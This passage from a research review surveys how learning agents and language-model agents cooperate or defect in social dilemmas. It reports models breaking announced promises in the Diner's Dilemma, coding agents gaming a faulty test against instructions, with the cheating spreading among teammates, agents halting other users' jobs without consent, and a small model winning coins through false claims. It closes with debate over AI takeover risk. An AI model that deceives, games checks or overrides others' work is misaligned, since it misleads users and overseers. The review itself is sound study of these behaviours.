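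Peysakhovich and Lerer also found that one prosocial agent helped a pair almost as much as two. Among five agents, making one prosocial helped a lot when it was at the center of a star-shaped network, but made little difference when all five were connected to each other. In a game where the group's success depended on whoever made the least effort, the agents coordinated badly even when all five were prosocial.

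In a group, the effect of w also depends on whether it applies to the sum of the others' payoffs or to their average. Suppose an agent can give up 1 unit of payoff to produce 3, which the whole group shares equally. In a group of five, the contributor loses 0.4 and each of the others gains 0.6. Contributing raises the agent's reward if w is above 1/6 when applied to the sum, or above 2/3 when applied to the average. In a group of ten, these thresholds rise to 0.26 and 2.3, so an agent that uses the average would have to give the others' average payoff more than twice the weight of its own.

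### Cooperators without defences

An agent that always cooperates does well with other cooperators, but a selfish partner can exploit it. Lerer and Peysakhovich measured this in the game Coins, where players can take each other's coins. They trained one pair of agents on the sum of both scores and another pair on their own scores. They also built a third agent, approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), which switches between the two trained policies. The table shows average scores per game.

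| Agent | With a copy of itself | Against a selfish agent | What its partner gains by cooperating instead of playing selfishly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 68 | −56 | −41 |
| Selfish | 2 | 2 | −58 |
| amTFT | 63 | −14 | 33 |

Only amTFT makes cooperation the better choice for its partner. It starts with the cooperative policy. Whenever its partner makes a move that this policy would not have made, amTFT simulates the rest of the game from that move and from the cooperative one to estimate how much the partner gained. It adds up these gains, and when the total passes a threshold, it plays selfishly for long enough to make the partner lose more than it gained, then returns to cooperation.

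It matters that amTFT measures gains and not just actions. Lerer and Peysakhovich also tested a version of Grim Trigger that switched permanently to selfish play after any unexpected move. It scored only 2 with a copy of itself because it treated harmless differences as defections, when there are many equally cooperative ways to move around the board.

They also trained new selfish learners against fixed partners. Learners paired with a pure cooperator learned to exploit it, while those paired with amTFT learned to cooperate, and both players scored higher. A designer who cares only about their own agent's score could therefore prefer amTFT to a selfish agent.

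Lerer and Peysakhovich engineered the reciprocity by writing the switching rule themselves. The agent also needs to know its partner's payoffs and be able to simulate the game. The method assumes that all fully cooperative policies are compatible and divide the total payoff in the same way. If they don't, two amTFT agents could classify each other as defectors.

### Learning reciprocity from uncertain loyalties

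Baker trained agents to reciprocate without writing a switching rule. Agents that meet only cooperators in training never see a defection, so nobody can be sure how they will respond to one. Baker's method, randomised uncertain social preferences (RUSP), therefore changes in every episode how much each agent's reward depends on the other agents' rewards.

At the start of an episode, RUSP divides the agents into random groups. Each agent's reward is a randomly weighted average of the payoffs in its group. Agents see these weights only with random noise added, and the amount of noise differs between agents.

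With two players, each agent is in a group of its own in half of the episodes, so both are selfish. In the other half, an agent's weight on its partner, relative to its weight on itself, is above Baker's c/b of 1/2 three times out of four. An agent therefore has a reason to cooperate unconditionally in about three out of eight episodes. It can't be sure what its partner's reward is, so it has to infer it from the partner's moves. Agents with unlabelled partners in the work of Weis and colleagues had to do much the same.

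Baker then tested the agents in the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, with selfish rewards and no noise. Agents trained only on selfish rewards always defected. RUSP agents cooperated with each other, and defected more against a player that always defected than against one that always cooperated. In a three-player version, an agent watched the other two play before its first move. It usually defected against a player it had seen defect, even though that player had never harmed it.

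The result depended on several details of the training:

- When all agents saw the same noisy weights, they ended in mutual defection.
- When agents in a group shared rewards equally and knew it, reciprocity never emerged.
- Each agent had a 10% chance of being replaced by a randomly chosen earlier version of itself. Without this, reciprocity was much less stable.

Earlier versions of the agents probably help by keeping partners varied after the current agents have settled into one way of playing. Random weights also raised the group's reward in Clean Up and Commons Harvest, but in those games it made no difference whether the agents were uncertain about the weights.

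### Guilt and envy

People often care about how payoffs compare, and not only about their total. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted a model of this from economics. An agent's reward is

own payoff − α × (average shortfall) − β × (average lead).

The shortfall is how far the agent is behind each of the other agents, and the lead is how far it is ahead, with a minimum of zero for both. Hughes and colleagues compare α to envy and β to guilt.

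In the donation game, an agent that defects against a cooperator gets b + c more than the cooperator does. Defecting raises the agent's own payoff by c, and guilt outweighs this gain when its weight β is above c/(b + c), which is 1/4 when b = 3 and c = 1. But neither guilt nor envy makes it worthwhile to cooperate with a defector. With enough guilt, the prisoner's dilemma therefore becomes a Stag Hunt, in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable.

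Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents on Clean Up and Commons Harvest. The agents compared running totals of recent rewards, because different agents receive rewards at different times. They could also fine each other, which lowered the sender's reward by 1 and the target's by 50.

Guilt worked well in Clean Up. Two of the five agents cleaned consistently, because cleaning produced apples for the others and so reduced their own lead. In Commons Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but a single envious agent stopped the others from taking all the apples by fining those who took too much. These fines greatly reduced the group's reward. Envy didn't help in Clean Up, because fining an agent doesn't teach it to clean.

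Part of the benefit comes from timing. Overharvesting reduces the apple supply only later, while guilt and envy change the reward as soon as one agent gets ahead. When Hughes and colleagues delayed these signals, the benefit disappeared.

In another of their experiments, one agent had all the apples and a button that sent the uneaten ones to a second agent, which could not repay the first. Selfish agents did not press the button. Agents with guilt pressed it significantly more often, even though this could only lower their own payoff.

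Hughes and colleagues describe guilty agents as "quite exploitable", and guilt worked only when most of the group had it. Later studies also found inequity aversion unreliable. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, found that its results were unstable in Clean Up with five agents and that it failed in a ten-agent version of Commons Harvest. In the tests by Mohamed and colleagues, inequity-averse agents in Commons Harvest had an average group return of −1,935, because they either almost stopped harvesting or fined one another.

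### Letting the reward evolve

Hughes and colleagues found their values of α and β by trying many combinations. *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* used an evolutionary search instead. Each agent's reward was its own payoff plus the output of a tiny neural network that took everyone's recent payoffs as input. The agents learned policies by reinforcement learning, while the reward networks evolved more slowly by mutation and selection.

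When each agent had its own reward network and selection depended on that agent's payoff, the networks evolved to reward selfish behavior. In the game Clean Up, these agents did no better than agents without a reward network, which collected almost nothing. Matching cooperative agents with each other did allow cooperation to evolve, but this required a reliable measure of how cooperative each agent was.

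It also evolved with random matching when all five players in an episode used the same reward network and selection depended on the group's total payoff. These groups did about as well as the hand-tuned agents of Hughes and colleagues. Valuing other agents' payoffs was enough in Clean Up, but the reward that evolved for Commons Harvest was more complex.

Evolving the rewards recreates the original conflict, because selection on individual payoffs favours selfish rewards, just as learning from them favours selfish policies. The researchers avoided this by scoring reward networks on the group's results, which meant they had already decided whose welfare should count.

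### Fines and payments between agents

Agents can also change each other's incentives directly, by rewarding cooperators or penalizing defectors. But some agent has to give up part of its own reward to do this, which creates a second dilemma about who does the punishing.

Dong and colleagues analysed a public-goods game for ten players. A player can contribute, defect, stay out for a fixed reward, or contribute and also pay 0.35 per defector to fine each one 2. Punishers earn less than other contributors whenever there are defectors to fine, so learning always favours contributing without punishing. Once the punishers have gone, defectors exploit the remaining contributors. From every starting mix of players, the population ended without cooperation.

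Dong and colleagues then added homophily, a tendency to behave like similar others. Contributors were either punishers or non-punishers, and with probability 0.2 the smaller group switched to match the larger. The volume of the region of starting mixes that led to cooperation grew from zero to more than 0.1 in their units, and stayed above 0.1 when they varied the game's parameters by 20%. Homophily helps cooperation only when punishers are already common, because otherwise it turns them into non-punishers.

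Dong and colleagues trained agents in Clean Up and Commons Harvest with a homophily term, which encouraged agents that behaved alike in the game to give similar fines and payments. In Clean Up with five agents, three learned to harvest and pay the other two to clean. Without the homophily term, payments to the cleaners fluctuated, and so did cooperation. The method then performed worse than all the methods they compared it with, including selfish learning, with either five or ten agents.

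In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) gave agents a more selective way to punish. Each agent trains a network to predict which actions by another agent would harm it most. It fines the other agent for those actions in proportion to the predicted harm, and punishes less often if earlier fines haven't reduced defection.

In a five-player public-goods game where a contributor gives up 1 and the group shares 3 equally, the contributor loses 0.4 overall. If each of the other four players fines a defector δ, contributing gives the higher reward when 4δ > 0.4, or δ > 0.1. In experiments, the agents cooperated fully when δ was at least 0.3, regardless of how much reward punishers gave up within the range tested. At δ = 0.2, they cooperated fully only when punishers gave up little.

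Targeting the fines was essential. In Coins, the group scored 24.6 when a trained network targeted them and almost zero when a random network did. Adjusting how often to punish made no difference when all agents used the method, but it saved money against opponents that ignored the fines.

Tang and colleagues avoid the second dilemma by using a fixed rule to set each fine, rather than letting agents decide whether to punish. An agent therefore can't learn to keep more reward by leaving punishment to others. In their proof, an agent expects to lose the same amount of reward from punishing whether it contributes or defects, so this loss cancels out when the two choices are compared.

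Fines and payments also have to be the right size. In Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange (MATE), agents reward each other with tokens of a fixed value. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, show that in the prisoner's dilemma the token must be worth at least P − S and at least (T − R)/3. With T = 0, R = −1, P = −2 and S = −3, a token of 1 is enough. If all the payoffs are multiplied by ten, the game keeps the same structure, but the token must be worth at least 10.

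DRIVE instead uses differences between the agents' rewards, which grow and shrink with the payoffs. An agent that is doing at least as well as it expected reports its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reported one. The first agent adds this difference to its training reward, and the neighbour subtracts it. If one player keeps exploiting another, this swaps the exploiter's payoff, T, with the exploited player's payoff, S. Cooperating is then always the better choice, because it earns R against a cooperator, where defecting would earn S, and T against a defector, where defecting would earn P.

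Altmann and colleagues tested both methods while the payoffs grew, shrank, jumped or oscillated. DRIVE kept the agents cooperating apart from brief dips when the payoffs came close to zero. With fixed tokens, cooperation deteriorated except when payoffs grew steadily in a harvesting game.

They also report that inequity aversion failed even when the payoffs stayed the same, but this comparison was unfair because they used a guilt weight of β = 0.05, which Hughes and colleagues had chosen for much longer games. With these payoffs, guilt outweighs the temptation to defect only when β is above 1/3.

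### Whose welfare counts, and who measures it

When an agent's reward gives enough weight to other agents' payoffs, cooperating no longer depends on finding a responsive partner. These experiments therefore show that learners find cooperation easily after a designer has decided whose payoffs count, found a way to measure them, and stopped the agents from gaming the measure. This doesn't show that selfish learners would find it easily.

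Including some agents' payoffs in the reward can harm those whose payoffs are left out. If two competing sellers each counted the other's profit as their own, they would have no reason to undercut each other, and high prices would be even easier to learn than they were for the selfish sellers in Calvano and colleagues' study. This would harm buyers unless the reward also included their losses.

A high total payoff can also hide an unequal split of work and rewards within the group. Mohamed and colleagues' prosocial agents collected the most apples in Clean Up, but they split into eaters and cleaners. The two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest ate nothing. Inequity-averse agents collected about 12% fewer apples but divided both the apples and the cleaning almost equally.

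Most of these methods give agents direct access to each other's rewards, which real agents rarely have. The more equal version that Mohamed and colleagues tested did not. Each agent learned to predict its own reward from its observations and actions, then used the same predictor to estimate the others' rewards from theirs. Agents with these "self-referenced preferences" reached the maximum group return in Escape Room. In Clean Up, they did about as well as agents given the true rewards. In Commons Harvest, the best version earned twice the return of selfish agents but less than agents given the true rewards.

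For inequity aversion in Clean Up, estimated rewards worked better than true ones. An agent that has just eaten an apple appears to be ahead of one that is cleaning, although the cleaner will soon have apples too. Agents that strongly disliked being ahead therefore stopped eating. The self-referenced agents avoided this by also estimating each agent's future rewards. But when they could see only part of the map, these estimates became misleading, and cooperation based on inequity aversion collapsed.

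Self-reference measures what an agent would get in another's place, which may not be what the other agent wants. Mohamed and colleagues tested this by making two of five agents value apples twice as much as the others did. Self-referenced agents still cooperated, but the two that valued apples more didn't receive more of them. Agents that knew the true rewards didn't give those two more apples either, so accurate measurement alone wouldn't have solved the problem.

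Agents can also learn to raise the measure without helping anyone. When Dong and colleagues included payments received in the reward for making payments, the agents learned to keep paying each other regardless of how the recipient acted, and these payments outweighed the rewards from the game. Tang and colleagues compared their method with one that gives agents a bonus for punishing. In Coins, both agents trained with that other method ended up punishing every action and never learned to collect coins. DRIVE relies on honest reports, and by its formula, an agent that understates its average reward raises both its neighbour's penalty and its own training reward.

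## Agents built on language models

Most of the learners described so far began with random policies, but agents built on language models start with habits from earlier training. In pretraining, their networks learn to predict human-written text. In post-training, they learn to imitate examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and to give answers that people or automated checks score highly. Before such a model plays a prisoner's dilemma, it has therefore been trained on a great deal of text about people who help, bargain and keep promises. That is why Byrnes exempts present language models from his prediction of ruthlessness.

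An agent built on a language model may already cooperate, whereas a randomly initialized network has to learn to. The important question for the language model is therefore whether it keeps cooperating when it trains on its own reward or works alongside agents that behave badly.

### Short games with famous rules

In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) placed 104 agents on a network in which each had six neighbours on average. In each of five rounds, every pair of neighbours played a prisoner's dilemma with the textbook payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each agent could identify the neighbour it was facing and see their last three rounds together. It also kept a private memory of up to two sentences, which it rewrote after every round.

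When all the agents ran on GPT-5.5, they cooperated in 95.4% of their decisions. Cooperation fell to 83.0% when the researchers told five randomly placed agents to exploit trust and never forgive. Among GLM-4.7 agents, the same instruction lowered cooperation from 77.9% to 65.4%.

Part of the fall is arithmetic, because the average includes the extremists. If nobody else had changed, five constant defectors would have lowered GPT-5.5's rate to about 91%. The ordinary agents' own rate must therefore have dropped from 95% to about 87%. Some of that is sensible retaliation, but only about one in twenty of their games was against an extremist. Even if they never cooperated with extremists at all, their cooperation with each other must have fallen to 92% or lower. (This assumes that the extremists had an average number of neighbours.)

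The 95.4% may not reflect GPT-5.5's normal behaviour, because each ordinary agent played a persona. The sample persona that Chen and colleagues print has a high sense of duty to society and identifies strongly with fairness and compassion, so the experiment partly measures how well the model plays considerate people. The prisoner's dilemma is also well known enough that a model can recognise it and recall the usual advice. Five rounds are too few to show a slow decline, and nobody trained the agents on their payoffs. The test shows that a language model can start out far more cooperative than a randomly initialised network, and that a few defectors can make it less cooperative.

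*CoopEval* (2026) tests six models in four social dilemmas, each combined with mechanisms that can sustain cooperation, such as repetition, reputation and contracts. According to *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), it found that the cooperation that comes from repeating a game deteriorates when the other players vary.

### Longer games and longer memories

*COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) examines at which stage of training a model's behaviour in repeated games changes. It compares three versions of models from seven small open-weight families, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters: the pretrained base model, the version after supervised fine-tuning, and a later "aligned" version trained on preferences or rewards. Copies of the same version played each other for 200 rounds. Their instructions put the chance of another round at 99%, and they saw either the last two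 rounds or the last forty.

In the donation game, each of three players could pay c to give b to each of the other two. The middle columns of the table show how often each version cooperated with forty rounds in view, when the total benefit to the others (2b) was 2.4 or 1.1 times the cost. The last column is an average over six games.

| Version | Benefit 2.4 times the cost | Benefit 1.1 times the cost | Change when history grows from 2 to 40 rounds |
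|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 54% | 54% | −1 point |
| Fine-tuned | 16% | 13% | −8 points |
| Aligned | 12% | 9% | −11 points |

Three Grim Trigger players would be in equilibrium here whenever γ, the chance of another round, is at least c/(2b), which is 0.91 even at the lower benefit. The actual chance was 99%, so patient players could have sustained the cooperation that the post-trained models gave up.

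The base models' higher rate may partly reflect random choice rather than goodwill. They cooperated 54% of the time whatever the benefit, which is close to what a model that ignored the payoffs and chose at random would do. But randomness alone can't explain why, in a game where one volunteer is enough to provide a benefit for everyone, base models volunteered 70–81% of the time and aligned ones 34–46%.

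Seeing more past rounds reduced cooperation in all seven model families after post-training, whereas longer memories helped cooperation in Stewart and Plotkin's simulations. Liu and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which a model that withdraws after a defection changes what its partner sees, and if neither readily resumes cooperating, each withdrawal prompts another. A defection that stays in view for forty rounds has more time to set off these withdrawals. Most of the effect was already present after supervised fine-tuning, and the further change in the aligned versions was too small to distinguish from chance.

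In another test, Liu and colleagues examined why the models cooperate. A player that cooperates for the sake of future rounds should stop in the last one. The researchers showed the models identical records of past play and told them either that this was the final round or that there was a 99% chance of another. In a public-goods game, the models contributed 74% of the time in the final round and 73% otherwise. In the donation game, they cooperated 61% and 64% of the time. The prospect of another round made much difference only in a game about restraint in using a common resource (44% and 59%). For the most part, then, these models weren't following the reasoning behind the folk theorem.

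Comparing models on a single decision can also mislead. In the volunteering game, aligned models cooperated about 3 points more than fine-tuned ones in a single decision, but 7 points less over 200 rounds. None of this involved training on the games, so it shows how ordinary post-training changes the models' initial behavior, not how selfish learning would then change it.

### Training on the agent's own reward

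Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on their own payoffs, with each model playing against itself. Their method, a multi-agent version of the policy gradient method GRPO, plays a batch of games from the same random seed and reinforces the moves that led to higher returns than in the rest of the batch.

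In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the researchers removed the game's name and called the actions A and B so that the models couldn't just recall the game. Every model at first earned more than the payoff for mutual defection, but all of them drifted towards defection during training.

The other two games involve bargaining. In one, two agents divide hats, books and balls that they value differently, and each submits a claim without talking to the other. In the other, Trust-and-Split, they divide ten coins after exchanging messages. Each agent privately holds rock, paper or scissors. The agent with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each at 1. If their claims add up to more than ten coins, they share the coins in proportion to their claims.

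If both agents claim everything, each gets five coins, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, or 27.5 on average. If the agent with the losing hand claims nothing instead, it gives up 5 and its partner gains 50, ten times as much. If each agent does this whenever it has the losing hand, both average 50 per round. Yet agents trained on individual reward ended up telling each other their hands honestly and then both claiming everything. The Qwen models briefly did better before collapsing into this greedy play, while the Llama and Gemma models went straight to it.

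Piche and colleagues compared this with two other training methods: rewarding each agent with the sum of both payoffs, and Advantage Alignment, the opponent-shaping rule that favours helping a partner when things have recently gone well and hurting it when they haven't. The table gives average payoffs per round in Trust-and-Split.

| Training | With a copy of itself | Against a selfishly trained agent | What the selfish agent earned |
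|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

As with smaller networks, agents trained on the sum of rewards cooperated almost perfectly but had no defence against exploitation. The Advantage Alignment agents defended themselves, and when the researchers trained a new selfish learner against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent, the learner learned to cooperate. The Advantage Alignment agents weren't entirely fair, however, earning 44.9 against the agents trained on the sum, who earned 37.1.

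Selfish training also produced agents that could exploit a much larger model. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters was trained against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the small model was taking more than its share. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and the larger model accepted this. GPT-5 nano could be exploited in a similar way, though this was shown in only one run.

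Advantage Alignment was not fully reliable. Two of its eight runs ended in greedy play, and all three runs with Olmo 3, a model from another family, broke down into malformed output. Advantage Alignment also needs the other agent's rewards during training. Lee and colleagues had failed to reproduce the method's results in small networks, and the team reporting this success includes some of the method's inventors.

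Without the shaping term, the agents became greedy in every run, even when they also trained against earlier versions of themselves. This doesn't rule out the approach that worked for Weis and colleagues' small sequence models, because earlier versions of one agent are much less varied than a pool of random strategies.

### Promises and broken promises

Agents that can talk could use promises to coordinate. Shi and colleagues tested whether agents keep their promises, using groups of five in six games of ten rounds. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the group, and then chose its real action, which could differ from the one it announced.

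How often a model broke its word depended mostly on the game. GPT-5.2 did so 15% of the time in a game where everyone's reward depends on the least effort anyone makes, so a player gains little by misleading the others. In the Diner's Dilemma, it did so 97% of the time. Across games, Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 0% to 62%, and Llama 4 Maverick from 10% to 99%.

In the Diner's Dilemma, five people split a restaurant bill equally. With the payoffs used here, ordering an expensive meal adds 3.8 to a diner's own payoff and takes 1.2 from each of the other four. Everyone gets 3 if all order cheap meals and 2 if all order expensive ones. Broken promises are a poor measure of defection, because an agent can also break its word by cooperating. GPT-5.2 agents announced cheap meals, ordered expensive ones and earned 2. Llama agents broke their word just as often, but they announced expensive meals,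 ordered cheap ones and earned 2.99.

When GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 shared a table, both defected by ordering expensive meals in every round. At first they announced cheap meals, but by the fourth round they were announcing their real orders. By then, their ratings of each other's trustworthiness had risen from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, but their payoffs hadn't changed.

A single Llama agent earned much less than the four agents it played with. It tended to order a cheap meal when the others announced that they would, but they then ordered expensive ones. It averaged 0.82 among GPT agents, which earned 2.37 each, and 0.02 among Claude agents, which earned 2.62. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. Gaps were much smaller in the other five games.

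In the games where agents broke promises most often, their private plans usually already described the deception. The prompt encouraged this, since it instructed agents to maximise their own outcome and had them state separately what they would do and what they would say. With this prompt, GPT-5.2 ordered the expensive meal every time, whereas GPT-5.5 with considerate personas cooperated 95% of the time in Chen and colleagues' experiment. The models and games also differed, but a tendency to cooperate is weak if a line in the prompt can switch it off.

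### How cheating spreads

Bad behaviour can also spread without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents problems with one faulty visible test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade workarounds and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could pass that test only by cheating, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

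Agents in teams could read the code their teammates submitted in the previous round. Code that passed the visible tests automatically received the label "accepted". The table combines several of the 17 experiments, all with the model GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A statement that code passing the tests is accepted, but no teammates' work | 44% |
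| A teammate's cheat, rejected in nearly every case by an AI reviewer | 34% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted and then reversed after an audit | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 94% |

A teammate's cheat shows an agent both how to cheat and that the system tolerates it. The method alone had a modest effect. When agents working alone saw the same kind of code without being told its source, cheating rose from 7% to 20%. A statement that cheating was accepted, which included no method, had a larger effect.

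The agents' behavior hurts whoever later relies on the code, but it didn't exploit their teammates, who lost nothing. The experiments are still relevant to cooperation because they show how quickly an agent can abandon a good habit. These agents changed after reading one file, with their weights fixed, whereas a gradient learner drifts to defection by updating its weights over many games.

The change was also easier to undo. After seeing a cheat accepted, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figure was 39%. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours, one planted cheater was enough to make cheating spread. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but on the next problem all 3,055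 agents followed the rules.

Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early. After one warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied a cheat that the system had already accepted. In the large networks, cheating stayed at 12% with warnings, compared with 30% without them.

Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so exposure to cheating doesn't corrupt every model. This resistance may not be a fixed trait of one developer's models, though, since Vaid cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

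### One agent per user

Even agents that aren't trying to exploit each other can serve a group badly. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared two ways of serving several people who share a limited resource. Either one agent, the coordinator, acted for everyone, or each person had a separate agent and the agents could message each other. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5. The first two rows show the value achieved as a share of the best possible, and the last shows how often an urgent patient got a timely appointment and the clinic also rebooked the patient who gave up the slot.

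| Shared resource | One coordinator | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|
| A budget for running AI jobs | 64% | 30% |
| Time to merge code before a release | 92% | 81% |
| A fully booked clinic's calendar | 84% | 71% |

In a fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user made a specific request. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the team did.

Replacing separate agents with a coordinator removes the conflict between them, much as training on a shared reward does. But the coordinator also has everyone's information in one place and needs no messages, so the gap between the two setups doesn't measure selfishness. Much of the gap came from poor coordination. As teams sharing the job budget grew from four to sixteen, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that ever did anything fell from 82% to 25%. In the meal and travel tasks, the special request had nearly always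 been delivered to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent ordered before the message entered its context.

The remedies support the same conclusion, because they raised success without changing whose interests an agent served. At the clinic, the Opus 5 team's success rate rose from 71% to 95%, higher than the coordinator's, when the agents were told to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call. For the meals and trips, blocking checkout until an agent had read its messages turned 73% of failed Opus 5 attempts into successes, compared with 46% when the researchers simply ran them again.

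GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Yet runs with such interference usually produced more total value, because the budget couldn't cover every job. Agents can also err by yielding too much. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) found in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* that models sometimes give up their own places in a computing queue for another agent.

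Conflicts of interest matter more when restraint benefits an agent only if others show it too. In the *OpenSocialJax* experiments, language-model agents understood that apples needed time to regrow, but ate them because they expected the other agents to eat them.

### Easy to reach, or easy to lose?

On one reading of these results, pretraining makes cooperation easy to reach. It certainly provides much of the skill that cooperation requires. The agents in Trust-and-Split could tell each other their hands in plain English, while a randomly initialized network would first have to learn to communicate. A model that starts out cooperative also meets cooperative partners when it plays copies of itself, so it doesn't have to discover mutual cooperation by luck.

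But an agent that cooperates often does not necessarily start in the cooperative basin of attraction. A selfish learner learns to cooperate when its partner responds to what it does, and it learns to defect if the partner cooperates almost as often after defection as after cooperation. A model that is considerate towards everyone resembles that unresponsive partner. One of Chen and colleagues' ordinary agents cooperated in three rounds out of five with an extremist that never cooperated. Language models do react to defection, but a useful reaction is aimed at the defector and ends when cooperation resumes. In Chen and colleagues' network, the ordinary agents also cooperated less with each other, and in Liu and colleagues' long games, agents cooperated less when they could see more of the past.

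The training evidence therefore better fits the other reading, that pretraining gives models a cooperative habit which selfish training wears away. Every model family that Piche and colleagues trained on individual reward ended up greedy, even where cooperating required a sacrifice only a tenth the size of the benefit it gave. That evidence is narrow, since it comes from two-player games in which open-weight models mostly trained against themselves. Most post-training rewards something else, such as answers that people prefer. Such post-training did not make Liu and colleagues' small models more cooperative in long games, but it may have helped Claude Opus 5.5 resist copying cheats.

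The effects of uncooperative partners are less settled, because they vary widely between models and can disappear when the task changes. Measuring how responsive a language model is to its partner's behavior before selfish training would be a more direct test of the two readings. If responsive models keep cooperating and merely generous ones don't, then a model's initial response to defection matters more than its initial level of cooperation.

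## From reciprocity to kindness towards those without power

An agent can respond to its partner only if the partner does something. Infants and most animals can gain a lot from an agent's help, but they can do little to return it or to punish a refusal.

### A partner that cannot respond

In the repeated donation game, cooperating increases a selfish agent's return only if γb(p − q) > c, where p − q is the partner's responsiveness. If the partner has no actions, p − q is zero, and each act of help lowers the agent's return by exactly c, however patient the agent is and however much the help benefits the partner. Policy gradient therefore reduces the probability of helping from every starting point.

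A partner that is merely weak can be in the same position. If it can return only a benefit r, smaller than b, an agent gains from cooperating with it only if γr(p − q) > c. With c = 1 and γ = 0.95, even a perfect tit-for-tat player must be able to return a benefit of more than about 1.05. As an agent becomes more capable, other agents' help may be worth less to it, so a partner can fall below this threshold without changing its behaviour.

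Opponent shaping doesn't encourage kindness towards the powerless, because LOLA's correction comes from the other agent's learning and is zero when that agent has no policy to change. Bystanders can encourage it by withholding a benefit b from anyone they see neglecting the powerless. If they see how the agent behaves with probability s, helping is in the agent's interest when γsb > c, which with b = 3 means that they must see it more than 35% of the time. Laws against cruelty to animals work partly in this way. But the incentive depends on the bystanders, so a selfish agent will stop helping when they aren't watching or lose interest.

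Reciprocity can even work against the powerless. If an agent's memory records inaction as defection, tit-for-tat helps a powerless partner in the first round and never again. Generous tit-for-tat would help that partner in two-thirds of rounds at b/c = 3, but further selfish training with the same partner would gradually remove this generosity.

A prosocial reward avoids the problem because helping then increases the agent's reward when wb > c, whether or not the partner can respond. Guilt had a similar effect in the experiment by Hughes and colleagues, where it led agents to send apples to another agent that could not give anything back.

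### Other ways to do the work of kindness

Some researchers hope that training among other agents will produce kindness anyway. An agent that gains by treating others well might come to value their welfare for its own sake, as people seem to have done. Sociopaths have not displaced everyone else, perhaps because people can often tell who really cares about them and prefer to deal with those who do.

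Nate Soares rejects this hope in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022). He argues that kindness spread among our ancestors because kind people had more children, presumably because they found it easier to form alliances. Adopting some of an ally's goals is one way to become trustworthy, but so are building a record of honesty, having a mind that others can read, and merging with the ally.

The multi-agent experiments support this premise. Tit-for-tat, Win-Stay-Lose-Shift and the policies that LOLA learners find all sustain cooperation, and selfish learners can reach each of them without any reward for a partner's welfare. But the experiments have little bearing on the evidence from human life, because their agents mostly see each other's moves, not their motives. They don't show whether an agent that visibly cares about its partners would attract more of them than one that visibly calculates its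 own advantage.

Soares's second premise is that human kindness has many adjustable details. People differ from other possible minds in how much of another's goals they adopt, how long their patience lasts, which kinds of cheating they notice, and how they guard against fakers. Power corrupts people in familiar ways, but it might corrupt an artificial mind in a way that nobody had thought to guard against. Even simple games leave such details open. At b/c = 3, a reciprocator that always returns cooperation can forgive from none to two-thirds of defections and still be stable.

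A reviewer of much of the writing on shard theory, which holds that reinforcement learning gives agents many context-dependent values instead of one goal, accepts part of this argument. The reviewer agrees that kindness won't arise by default and that rerunning something like evolution would almost always end badly, but thinks that kindness has a basin of attraction and that designers could copy the relevant machinery from the human mind without repeating the history that produced it. Both sides therefore agree that somebody has to aim for kindness, but disagree about how precise that aim has to be.

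Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object to the whole style of argument. They complain that a later version by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, which predicts that AI will have alien preferences and draws an analogy with evolution, offers no theory that data could refute. That criticism is fair for claims about minds in general, but the no-leverage argument is easy to test, since it predicts what a selfish learner will do with a partner that has no actions.

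### Could an AI be slightly kind?

A very powerful agent might need only a little kindness to leave weaker beings a good life. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, made this case in an exchange with Soares. He measures kindness by the share of its resources that an agent would spend on helping weak agents get what they want. He argues that people spend well over a millionth of theirs this way, so he finds it strange to be confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth. People became kind without anyone designing them to be, and AI systems might too, since they learn to imitate kind people and earn reward for pleasing them. He still thinks an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people.

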